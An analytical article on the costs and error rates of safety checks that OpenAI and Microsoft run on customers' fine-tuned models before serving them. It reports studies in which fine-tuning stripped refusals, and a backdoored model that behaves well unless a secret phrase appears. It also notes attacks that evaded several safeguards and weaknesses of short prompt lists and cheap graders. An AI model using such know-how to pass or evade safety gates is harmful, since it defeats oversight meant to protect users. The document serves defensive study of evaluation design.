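# What it costs to safety-check fine-tuned models before release, and who pays

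## How a provider checks a fine-tuned model before serving it

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, so that the model does one job better or answers in a particular style. Several companies sell it as a hosted service, in which the provider hosts the base model, runs the fine-tuning and serves the result. The customer, an organisation or person, supplies the training data and sends requests to a private version of the model, but does not receive its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that let customers fine-tune their models or had announced plans to.

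Most fine-tuned models do routine work, such as sorting documents, translating in a house style, or producing output in a fixed format. *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, gives the example of NI, a maker of test and measurement systems. NI tuned GPT-4 on LabVIEW, its graphical programming language, which the original training data had not covered. By its own metrics, NI got results at least twice as good as with any other method it had tried, but Microsoft sells the fine-tuning service and has an interest in publishing favorable results.

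Some providers put a tuned model through a release gate, a set of checks it must pass before they will serve it. OpenAI and Microsoft both document their gates, and customers' posts on support forums and a number of controlled studies provide further evidence. Neither company's documentation gives a rejection rate or an error rate, so outsiders can't precisely estimate what either gate costs.

### One job, from upload to release

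A tuning job is one run of fine-tuning, from file upload to a usable model or a rejection. Each line of the uploaded file holds a sample conversation, usually made up of a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user's message, and the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Microsoft has the same minimum but advises hundreds or thousands, and its software checks the file's format automatically.

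The next part of the gate is the data screen, which inspects the training file before training starts. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, flag harmful content, and the provider rejects a file that has too much of it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) presents this input screening as the focus of current safeguards, which understates the role of the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft run later in the job.

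If the file passes, training begins. The provider's software searches for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes the customer's answers most probable. For examples numbered i, each with a system prompt s, a user message u and a target answer a, it minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the weights of the original model. Nothing in that expression rewards the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests. If the customer's file contains no refusals, nothing holds the old ones in place. Training takes minutes to hours, according to Microsoft. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the file) the service saves a checkpoint, a complete working copy of the model at that moment.

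After training, the provider runs the model evaluation, which prompts the tuned model and grades its answers. A classifier or another language model labels each answer as harmful or not. The provider releases the model to the customer if the share of harmful answers is no higher than the pass threshold, which is usually set per category. Otherwise, the provider withholds the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

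OpenAI began evaluating one customer's fine-tuned model only after training had finished, according to a log posted on its developer forum as *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. At 16:18:34 the system recorded two checkpoints and a finished model, and in the same second it began checking the model against OpenAI's usage policies. The evaluation hit an internal error, and the job failed after retries. This order affects cost because the provider has already used the computing power needed for training by the time an evaluation can reject the model.

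### Why providers check at all

Microsoft introduced its safety check for fine-tuned models in May 2024, together with fine-tuning for GPT-4. AliciaFrame said Microsoft did so because customers worried about accidentally removing the built-in safeguards and because it wanted to stop bad actors from deliberately adapting a powerful model. Experiments had already supported both concerns.

Most later work starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, using the policy, the request and a scoring guide.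 The study's "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona, no harmful content, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
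| Alpaca, a common benign dataset, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another benign dataset, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The run with 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. None of those examples overlapped with the test requests, so the model had not just memorised a few bad answers. Stanford HAI's brief, which has the same authors as the study, interprets the result as a broad removal of guardrails that exposed behaviour already present in the model.

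The Alpaca and Dolly rows matter more to the economics of a pre-release check than the more dramatic rows. A customer with no bad intent, using data that thousands of researchers had used, ended up with a model that complied with roughly a quarter to a third of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model forgets its earlier safety training, or training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. They imagined a school that fine-tunes a tutoring chatbot, trusts the original safeguards and discovers too late that they are gone. The provider has a stake too, because its own service would be producing the harmful answers.

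Screening the training data alone would not have solved this. OpenAI already screened training files in 2023, but its screen blocked none of the 100 openly harmful examples, and its separate moderation tool flagged only 21% of the harmful answers in them. A better screen was possible. When GPT-4 graded the examples, it gave all 100 the top harmfulness score. But neither GPT-4 nor any other tool the researchers tried flagged the obedient-persona examples, and Alpaca contained nothing to flag, so the damage showed only when someone questioned the finished model.

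Providers can also try to limit the damage during training by mixing in examples of proper refusals. In the same study, 100 such examples cut the harmfulness rate of the worst GPT-3.5 model from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, the best mixture cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above what it was before fine-tuning.

All of these numbers describe old models and the safeguards of 2023, but newer models are still vulnerable to deliberate attack. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports near-maximum harmfulness scores on models from several major providers, including closed models behind moderated fine-tuning services. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past four safeguards at once: a data screen, added safety examples, a model evaluation, and classifiers on the answers served to users. These attacks don't show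 how much an honest customer's data weakens the safety of a 2026 model, and the Alpaca figure isn't a reliable estimate of that either.

### OpenAI's gate

OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, and the procedure was still in its documentation in June 2026, although the company had by then closed the platform to new customers. After training, it assesses the model in 13 categories:

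- hate, and separately hate that includes threats of violence
- harassment that includes threats
- instructions for self-harm, and separately statements of intent to self-harm
- sexual content, and separately sexual content involving minors
- violence
- illicit acts, meaning advice on how to commit them
- propaganda
- advice that violates OpenAI's policies
- sensitive data, and separately highly sensitive data

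Each category has its own pass threshold, fixed in advance. If too many of a model's test answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment, even if it passes the other twelve.

OpenAI's guide does not state the thresholds, the number of test prompts or what the prompts contain. Several of the definitions are also very broad or circular. "Violence" covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which, read literally, includes most history books. "Advice" means advice that violates OpenAI's policies. A customer has to guess whether a model will pass, because the result depends almost entirely on the unpublished numbers and on how the grader applies the definitions.

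Customers in the forum thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* quoted error messages from an evaluation labelled "refusals_v3", which had failed on particular categories for a particular snapshot of the model. Judging by the label, the test may count refusals, and the wording of the messages suggests that the system evaluates categories and snapshots separately. OpenAI also lets customers use the checkpoints from the last three epochs. If it checked only the final one, customers could use the other two unchecked, so one job may well need several evaluations.

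OpenAI also screens the training file, though its guide describes only the checks after training. OpenAI told the customer who started the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* that their file contained too many examples that violated its usage policies, or was meant to produce outputs that did. The customer disputed this, saying that the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing in it, even at a very sensitive setting. Outsiders can't tell who was right without seeing the file.

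### Microsoft's gate

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure, and documents both parts of its safety check more openly. The fullest account is the 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*.

The data screen runs automatically while the service imports the file. It covers four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If it detects content above a set severity level in any category, the job fails before training begins.

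After training, Azure simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often the answers contain harmful content in the same four categories. Microsoft says it tests base models the same way. If the rate is above what Microsoft considers acceptable, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft does not explain on the page how the simulation works, but it probably resembles a general safety-testing tool that the company describes on the same platform. In that tool, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned for the purpose generates attacks on the customer's application, and a second GPT-4o model labels the answers from very low to high risk.

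Customers cannot change the gate's thresholds. Some can loosen the content filters that Azure applies to a model in use, but this does not affect the gate. Ayala (2025) describes an example in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and already had approval to modify the filters, but the data screen still rejected its file for violence. The flagged lines were the ones the classifier needed to learn from. The approval was close to verified access, in which a provider sets looser limits for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, but it did not cover the gate.

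To protect privacy, Microsoft runs the evaluations in a separate private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource, and keeps only the verdict of deployable or not deployable. Corporate customers will like this, but if one of them contests a rejection, Microsoft may have no stored answers to review.

The 2025 page names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while Microsoft's overview of May 2026 also lists GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for tuning. Microsoft's data-privacy page from the same month confirms that the company still evaluates tuned models for harmful answers and logs only the verdict. It does not repeat the four categories or mention thresholds, so those details are about a year older. The check also applies to unfinished models. If a customer pauses a job, the checkpoint can be deployed only after the safety evaluations are complete.

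Microsoft's four categories omit the areas where benign tuning weakened safeguards most consistently in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments: malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. A model that had lost its refusals mainly in those areas might therefore pass the check in Azure. OpenAI's "illicit" category would plausibly catch the malware and the fraud.

### What a gate costs and what it prevents

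Every job uses computing to run the screen, generate the test answers and grade them, whether or not the model turns out to be harmful, and every customer has to wait. Only some customers face a false rejection, in which the provider refuses to train or serve a model that would have been acceptable in its intended use. These customers lose the work that went into the data. Some complain, and someone at the provider has to spend time on the dispute. Others give up or buy from a competitor, and the provider loses their business.

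False rejections do happen, although the public cases are single reports. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer described tuning a model to turn questions about data into plans for analysis. The customer said that a dataset that had passed earlier now failed with the same seed and settings. If the report is accurate, the safety check was at fault. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

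The benefit of a pre-release safety gate is the harm it prevents. The gate should work best against accidents, because the owner of an accidentally weakened model isn't hiding anything and ordinary test questions will expose the problem. Deliberate attackers are harder to stop. Qi and colleagues trained a GPT-3.5 model to behave well unless a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary test questions and 63.3% when the phrase was added. Such a model is a missed harmful model, meaning that it passes the gate but would cause the harm the gate is meant to prevent.

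If a provider had used this test with, for example, a 5% pass threshold, the attacker's model with the secret phrase would have passed. Untouched GPT-3.5 Turbo, running with Alpaca's standard system prompt, scored 5.5% and would have failed. A 4% threshold would have caught the attacker's model but also rejected a larger number of harmless models.

How often each of these errors occurs depends on the base rate, the share of tuning jobs that are harmful. If five of every ten thousand jobs are harmful, a check that wrongly rejects 1% of the rest will turn away about a hundred honest customers to catch at most five harmful models. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives a base rate in its documentation. They may not know it, since a harmful model that passes the check looks like any other model that passes.

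## Estimating the computing cost and delay per job

A provider can estimate the cost of a model evaluation from the number of test answers and the price of producing and grading each one:

cost per job = K × C × N × S × (G + R) + H

K is the number of checkpoints the provider tests, C the number of harm categories, N the number of prompts per category, and S the number of answers it collects for each prompt. G is the price of generating one answer, R is the price of grading it, and H is the average cost of human review per job. Providers price computing by the token, a fragment of a word that averages about four characters in English, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads:

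G = (tokens read × input price) + (tokens written × output price)

R has the same form, with the grader's token counts and prices.

### A worked budget

The prices below come from *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list, as of November 2026. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its test or name its grader, so most of the other entries are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 13 | OpenAI's guide |
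| Prompts per category | 200 | assumed |
| Answers per prompt | 1 | assumed |
| Tokens the tuned model reads and writes per answer | 200 and 300 | assumed |
| Tokens the grader reads and writes per answer | 1,000 and 100 | assumed |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 mini, per million tokens read and written | $0.80 and $3.20 | price list |
| Tuned GPT-4.1, per million tokens read and written | $3 and $12 | price list |
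| GPT-6.2 Sol as grader, per million tokens read and written | $2 and $10 | price list; choice of grader assumed |

The grader's 1,000 tokens are the conversation plus 500 tokens of instructions. With these numbers, 2,600 conversations with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini cost $2.91 to generate and $7.80 to grade, or $10.71 per checkpoint. For a tuned GPT-4.1, the total is $18.72. If the provider tests all three checkpoints that OpenAI lets customers use, the bill is $32.14 for the smaller model and $56.16 for the larger one.

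These are retail prices, so they probably overstate what the computing costs OpenAI. They are a better estimate of the real cost when the provider is short of capacity, because the test then uses machines that could be serving paying customers.

The cost depends heavily on the guess of 200 prompts. A 330-prompt test, the size Qi and colleagues ran in 2023, would cost $1.36 per checkpoint. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a much larger suite for general-purpose models, with 200 tasks, 1,000 items per task and five repetitions of each item. At the same price per conversation, those million model calls would add $4,120 to every tuning job. A developer can spend that much on a new base model, but not on each customer's variant.

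Longer conversations are also expensive, because the model processes the whole exchange again before each reply. If a test conversation has five rounds, each with a 200-token message and a 300-token answer, the tuned model processes 6,000 input tokens and generates 1,500 per conversation. Testing one GPT-4.1 mini checkpoint then costs about $43, four times as much as before, though OpenAI's discount for repeated input would lower this somewhat. Azure's check simulates a conversation, so Microsoft may also have to pay for a second model to play the attacker.

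The budget assumes that the grader checks each answer once, and only for the harm the prompt was meant to provoke. Microsoft's evaluation service for customers has a separate evaluator for each kind of harm, which returns a severity score from 0 to 7 with a written reason. Running 13 such graders on every answer would raise a provider's grading cost from $7.80 to $101.40.

Human review could easily cost more than the computing. If we assume that a reviewer is paid $60 an hour and reads 50 answers at a minute each, one review costs $50. If we also assume that one job in twenty gets a review, H averages $2.50 per job.

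### Small jobs and large jobs

The size of the test doesn't depend on the size of the customer's file. OpenAI charges $5 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 mini and $25 for GPT-4.1. A file of 50 examples with 300 tokens each, run for three epochs, comes to 45,000 training tokens, or $0.23 on GPT-4.1 mini. The two larger bills in the table come from the forum thread *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, where an OpenAI customer reported paying about $5 for earlier jobs and $500 for a big one. The comparison assumes those jobs also used GPT-4.1 mini.

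| Training bill | Test of one checkpoint ($10.71) | Test of three checkpoints ($32.14) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.23 (50 examples) | 48 times the training bill | 143 times |
| $5 | 2.1 times | 6.4 times |
| $500 | 2% | 6% |

Testing one checkpoint would cost less than a tenth as much as training only if the job used more than 21 million training tokens. The starter jobs that OpenAI recommends are far smaller.

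The cost of the data screen, by contrast, rises with the size of the file. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna, a small model, at $0.05 per million input tokens in a table where other models are at half price, which implies a standard rate of about $0.10. At that rate, having Luna read a file of 50 million tokens would cost about $5, and the 50-example file would cost a fraction of a cent. A provider worried about small customers can therefore afford a thorough data screen more easily than a thorough model evaluation, though the screen can't replace the evaluation.

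How long the customer uses the model also matters, because a safety test that covers two years of use costs little per day. OpenAI will stop accepting new tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027 and will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January. A model tuned on the last day would need the same test for about eight days of use.

### How long the check takes

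In principle, the test can be quick. If each conversation takes eight seconds to generate and grade, 2,600 would take almost six hours one after another, but about seven minutes with 50 running at once. Running them in parallel uses the same number of tokens, so the delay depends mainly on how many machines the provider sets aside.

The most detailed public timings come from failed jobs. In the February 2026 log from *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, training took about 47 minutes. The system then began its safety evaluation, retried it after 11 minutes, and retried it again after another 30 before the job failed on an internal error. The customer therefore waited at least 41 minutes after training finished and received no model. The second wait lasted 30 minutes and one second, which looks more like a timeout than a completed test.

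A customer posted a similar log in May 2026 under the title *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. Training took about 45 minutes. The first evaluation attempt failed within a second, and the third began ten minutes later. The customer had hit the same fault three times, on two base models.

Even the training times in these logs are approximate. In the February log, two checkpoints 873 training steps apart are timestamped to the same second, and in the May log, the first checkpoint is timestamped two seconds after the job started, so the system evidently doesn't always log events when they happen. The May job took nearly as long as the February one, with about a sixth of the steps. The base models were different, and the batch sizes may have been too, but some of the May job's 45 minutes were probably spent loading the model or waiting for a machine.

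Logs of jobs that passed are much harder to find, because people seldom post about successful jobs on support forums. OpenAI's guide includes the record of one, a May 2025 job that used GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in that family. The job took 15 minutes and 16 seconds from creation to finish. It had only 1,700 training tokens, which would cost less than a cent at GPT-4.1 mini's price, so training must have taken very little of that time. If OpenAI recorded the finish only after the safety check, the check took at most 15 minutes. This is only one tiny job, but it is better evidence of normal delay than the two failures.

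When the evaluation service breaks down, it delays harmless models as well as harmful ones. Several customers in the February thread got the same error with different training files, and according to the May post, the fault eventually cleared on OpenAI's side without an official explanation. During an earlier round of errors, a customer in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* described finished jobs that hung for a long time before failing, even after OpenAI had rolled out a fix. In both logs, OpenAI's system rejected a model it couldn't test. This is safer than releasing the model, but it means the whole tuning service goes down whenever the evaluation service does.

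Some outages are harder to attribute to safety checks. In *Fine-tuning jobs experiencing delays* (2025), a status notice from 11 September, OpenAI traced a delay to the "finalizing step" of new jobs but didn't explain whether that step includes the safety evaluation. OpenAI fixed that problem, then found that new jobs couldn't start, and took about seven hours to recover fully.

### Waiting in the queue

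The longest delays that customers report come before training starts, and the model evaluation doesn't directly cause them. In *Fine-tuning job* (2025), a customer's job passed file validation on 25 September and then sat in the queue. Others in the thread reported waits of 22, 25 and about 40 hours. The day after the first job stalled, OpenAI's *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (2025) attributed the latency to high load. OpenAI declared the problem solved almost 22 hours after that notice.

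The same thing happened in spring 2026, when a customer who started the thread *Is the fine tuning servers down again?* had waited two days to tune GPT-4.1 mini on a 200-megabyte file with 255,000 rows. Someone confirmed in a reply that the queue was unusually full and warned that some jobs could take up to 24 hours. The thread also includes a complaint that starting a job used to take three to five minutes.

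Customers can make these delays worse without knowing it. Someone in the 2025 thread cancelled a job after 22 hours, thinking it was stuck, and started again. In the 2026 thread, users were first advised to keep restarting the job until it worked, and later to leave a validated job in the queue. A status message showing whether a job was queueing, training or being evaluated would have helped, and would cost the provider almost nothing.

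A 15-minute evaluation adds little to a day-long wait. But if the provider runs tests and training on the same machines, a test that uses more computing could lengthen the queue for everyone. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes enough to tell how large that effect is.

### Short tests first

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to give every model a short test and continue only where the result is doubtful. Suppose the provider starts with 30 prompts per category. A category with no harmful answers passes, and any other category gets the remaining 170 prompts. A model that never answers harmfully then needs 390 conversations instead of 2,600, which reduces the cost of testing a GPT-4.1 mini checkpoint from $10.71 to $1.61.

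Most models will occasionally give a harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1% in every category, the chance of seeing none in 30 prompts is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so about a quarter of the categories go on to the long test. The average cost is then $3.98, a saving of 63%. Detection is weaker, however, because a category with a true rate of 5% has a 21% chance of getting through the short test without a harmful answer. Starting with 60 prompts cuts that chance to 5%, but reduces the saving on the model with a 1% rate to 38%.

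Pilditch, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, developed optstop, a software package that applies this idea more flexibly. As answers come in, it estimates the score and a credible interval, the range in which the true value probably lies. It stops the test when the interval is narrower than a width the tester chose. In nine trial settings, each with about 2,000 planned answers, it would have eliminated between 57% and 97% of the answers. The average score differed from the full run's by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

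A release gate is unlikely to save as much. Pilditch planned ten answers to each of about 200 items, which left a lot of repetition to remove, whereas the budget above has only one answer per prompt. The chosen width was also five percentage points, which is too coarse to tell a 3% harmful rate from a 5% one.

Optstop has a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated score falls below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so it samples for longer. None of the nine main trials triggered this, because the lowest score was about 5%. But a well-behaved tuned model should give almost no harmful answers in most categories, so the safeguard would apply to the models most often tested at a release gate. The safeguard applies only to low scores, so a provider that scored safe answers as 1 and harmful ones as 0 would get results close to 1 and lose the protection.

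*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, points out that testing in rounds also takes longer. Each round has to finish before the next can start. Customers would hardly notice two rounds of a few minutes each, but a method that picks every prompt based on the previous answer can't run 50 conversations at once on the same model.

### Fewer prompts

Some prompts reveal much more than others. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gives each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A model with overall safety θ answers safely with probability

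P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the information in its answer is a²P(1 − P). The information is greatest when the outcome is uncertain and the prompt discriminates well. An adaptive test estimates θ from the answers so far, asks the most informative remaining prompt, and repeats.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and came close to the ability estimates from the full set. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. It cut the number of prompts by at least 80% wherever the short test could closely reproduce the full test's ranking of models (a rank correlation above 0.90). On AIR-Bench 2024, it cut the number by up to 99.9%, from 5,694 prompts to about six. Using a fixed short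 list for every model cut the number by 80% to 99.8%.

But these experiments measured how well a short test ranks models, while a provider gating releases has to decide whether one model is above or below a limit in each category. Six prompts can't cover each of OpenAI's 13 categories even once. A provider would need a separate short test for every category and would lose much of the saving.

When building their fixed lists, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded prompts on which nearly all models behaved alike. This works for ranking models, but a gate is partly meant to find the unusual tuned model that answers a request every ordinary model refuses, and the discarded prompts are the ones that would expose it. A short fixed list is also easier for an attacker to learn and train against.

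An adaptive test avoids the fixed list, but it needs good estimates of a and b. Spagliardi and colleagues had results from 29 to 82 models per benchmark. A provider could use results from its own customers' models if it keeps them. Microsoft stores only the verdict, so it would have no record of which prompts those models failed. An adaptive test also gives each model different prompts, so two customers with similar models could fail on different questions, which makes the results harder to compare or reproduce.

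Savings from comparing models carry over even less well. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) cut the number of items by 32% and the cost by 39% relative to a fixed-length adaptive test, by stopping once the results distinguished two models and by running more of the tests on the cheaper model. A gate could also stop early once a model is clearly on one side of the pass threshold, but it can't test a cheaper model in place of the one the customer wants to use.

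### Cheaper graders and fewer checkpoints

Grading makes up almost three quarters of the $10.71 budget, so it is an obvious place to save. Using GPT-6 Luna at the implied standard rate cuts the grading bill from $7.80 to $0.39. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier free to customers, although it still pays for the computing. A weak grader can miss harmful answers, as OpenAI's 2023 moderation tool did. The current classifier may be much better, but a provider should test it on answers from tuned models before relying on it.

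A sensible compromise is to have the small model grade every answer and send those it flags as harmful or doubtful to the stronger one. If it sends a tenth of the answers, grading costs $1.17 in total. The stronger grader can then correct false alarms, but it never receives the harmful answers that the small model wrongly passed. Those errors make the gate look both cheaper and more permissive, and the provider won't notice them unless it also sends a random sample of passed answers to the stronger grader.

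Providers can also save money by accepting a delay. OpenAI takes 30% off the standard price of GPT-6.2 Sol for eligible requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off for those that can wait up to eight. On the $7.80 grading bill, the longer wait saves $3.12. That isn't worth the delay if a customer's engineers are waiting for the model, but it is reasonable for a job that runs overnight.

Testing one checkpoint instead of three cuts the cost of automated testing by two thirds. The provider must then either block the customer from using the other two or test them on request, which moves the delay to deployment. Azure also tests the checkpoint from a paused job, so a customer who pauses twice may trigger two extra tests.

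Neighbouring checkpoints can differ in safety, so it is a bad idea to save more money by testing one and assuming the others are equally safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints from two base models and two datasets and found that safety scores often varied across random seeds, numbers of epochs and repeated sampling. A result for the third epoch is therefore weak evidence about the second, and a single answer per prompt may not give a reliable result even for the checkpoint the provider tested.

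None of these savings makes much difference for a model with a secret trigger, because a test that doesn't include the trigger will miss it whether it uses 390 ordinary prompts or 2,600. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), a study of auditing agents, also stresses the danger of secret triggers.

Some of the savings can be combined. Suppose a provider tests only the checkpoint it will serve, starts with 30 prompts per category, and sends a tenth of the answers to the stronger grader. For a GPT-4.1 mini model with a 1% harmful rate, the average computing cost falls from $32.14 to about $1.52. That is still nearly seven times the cost of training on 50 examples, but less than the $2.50 per job assumed for human review.

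## Setting the pass threshold

A provider that has paid for a model evaluation still has to decide how many harmful answers a model can give and still pass. A stricter threshold stops more harmful models but also turns away more customers with safe ones. A longer test can reduce both errors, but for a test of a given size, the provider can only reduce one by accepting more of the other.

### When to reject a model

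Let p be the probability that a model is harmful, given everything the provider knows about it. L is the loss from a false rejection and H is the loss from a missed harmful model. Rejecting the model costs (1 − p)L on average, because a rejection does damage only if the model was harmless. Releasing it costs pH on average. The provider should therefore reject when

pH > (1 − p)L

which rearranges to

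p > L / (L + H)

This is a standard result. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers the general case, in which different errors carry different penalties, and medical researchers use the same rule to judge diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

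If releasing a harmful model is 100 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the provider should reject any model whose chance of being harmful is above 1/101, or about 1%. That includes a model with a 95% chance of being harmless. The customer will probably think this is unfair, and most models rejected at those odds will in fact be harmless.

L and H vary from job to job. L is small for someone trying out 50 examples and large for a company that has promised its customers a launch date. H depends on the kind of harm, which is a good reason to give each category its own threshold, as OpenAI does. The threshold a provider chooses also depends on how much of each loss it bears.

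A 5% pass threshold is a share of answers, whereas the limit in the decision rule, L/(L + H), is a probability that the whole model is harmful. A model that gives 6% harmful answers doesn't have a 6% chance of being harmful. To get from the test result to that probability, the provider needs the base rate.

### Why most rejections can be wrong

In this hypothetical example, 50 of 10,000 tuning jobs are harmful, and the gate catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest.

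| | Rejected | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 rejections (18%) are correct, even though the gate isn't especially inaccurate. It rejects just 2% of harmless jobs and catches nearly all of the harmful ones, but harmless jobs are so much more common that they make up most of the rejections.

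By the decision rule, the rejections are still worthwhile if 18% is above L/(L + H), so H must be more than 4.4 times L. Only 5 in 9,756 of the models that pass are harmful, so the provider should release them unless H is more than about 1,950 times L. The test therefore improves the decision only when H/L is between those two values, and its own cost narrows the range slightly. Below the range, the provider would do better to release everything, and above it, not to offer fine-tuning at all.

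The share of correct rejections depends heavily on the base rate. With the same gate:

| Harmful jobs per 10,000 | Correct rejections | False rejections | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 70% |

A provider that sees customers win most of their disputes may therefore have a good test and very few customers who submit harmful models. It can raise the share of rejections that are correct by testing more accurately. At the middle base rate, nearly half of the gate's rejections would be correct if it wrongly rejected 0.5% of harmless models instead of 2%.

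The assumed 2% is at least plausible. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which describes a detector for poisoned training data, includes a trial on 48 clean tuned models. In three runs with different random seeds, the detector wrongly flagged one, two and one of them, or 2% to 4%. Three of the four false alarms were for the same model, so running the test again would not have helped that customer. The model used the word "record" in at least 89 of its 90 answers. The word was a harmless result of the model's task, but the detector can't distinguish such a word from biased content without information about what the model was trained to do.

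### Chance and the number of prompts

Even a perfect grader leaves room for bad luck, because the provider sees only a sample of a model's answers. Suppose the provider asks 100 prompts in a category and allows at most five failures. A model whose true failure rate is 3% will then be rejected with probability

Σ C(100, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 100. The result is 8%. That may sound tolerable, but the model has to pass every category. If it has the same 3% rate in 13 independent categories, it fails at least one with probability 1 − 0.92¹³, or about two times in three.

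The table adds a model with an 8% failure rate in one category and shows how often it gets through that category.

| Prompts per category | Most failures allowed | 3% model fails a given category | 3% model fails at least one of 13 | 8% model passes the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 35% | over 99% | 4% |
| 100 | 5 | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| 100 | 8 | 0.3% | 4% | 59% |
| 200 | 10 | 4% | 41% | 7% |
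| 500 | 25 | 0.5% | 7% | 0.6% |

With 100 prompts, the provider can keep either false rejections or missed harmful models low, but not both. With 500 prompts and the same 5% limit, the chance of a false rejection falls from 67% to 7%, and the 8% model almost never gets through. This is expensive because the provider has to generate and grade five times as many answers.

Suppose the provider wants to reject no more than 2% of models that have a 3% failure rate in every category. With 100 prompts per category, it has to allow up to nine failures in each, and the 8% model then passes 72% of the time. With 500 prompts per category, it can allow up to 27 failures, and the 8% model passes less than 2% of the time.

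The decision rule can help choose between the first three rows. Suppose a test has one category, every harmless model has a 3% failure rate, every harmful one has 8%, and 50 in 10,000 models are harmful. A model that fails six times in 100 then has only a 1.2% probability of being harmful, while one that fails ten times has a 44% probability. The provider should allow up to eight failures if H is 4 times L, five if it is 100 times L, and three if it is 1,000 times L. Real models don't fall into two neat groups, but a provider can make the same calculation from the failure rates it has measured.

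The two-in-three figure is a bad case. Most honest customers' models probably fail close to 0% of the time in most categories, and more often only in one or two related to the customer's work. A model with a 3% failure rate in two categories and 0% in the rest would be rejected about 16% of the time. The formula also assumes each model gets a new random set of prompts. If the provider reuses the same prompts, one model's results vary less between tests, but any oddity in those prompts affects every customer the same way.

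Letting customers retrain and resubmit as often as they like also weakens the threshold. The 8% model passes a single 100-prompt test 18% of the time, but it has a 45% chance of passing at least one of three. Banning retries would be a mistake, because honest customers benefit from them too. A better solution is to combine the results of near-identical jobs instead of letting the latest test replace the earlier ones.

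### How much real test results vary

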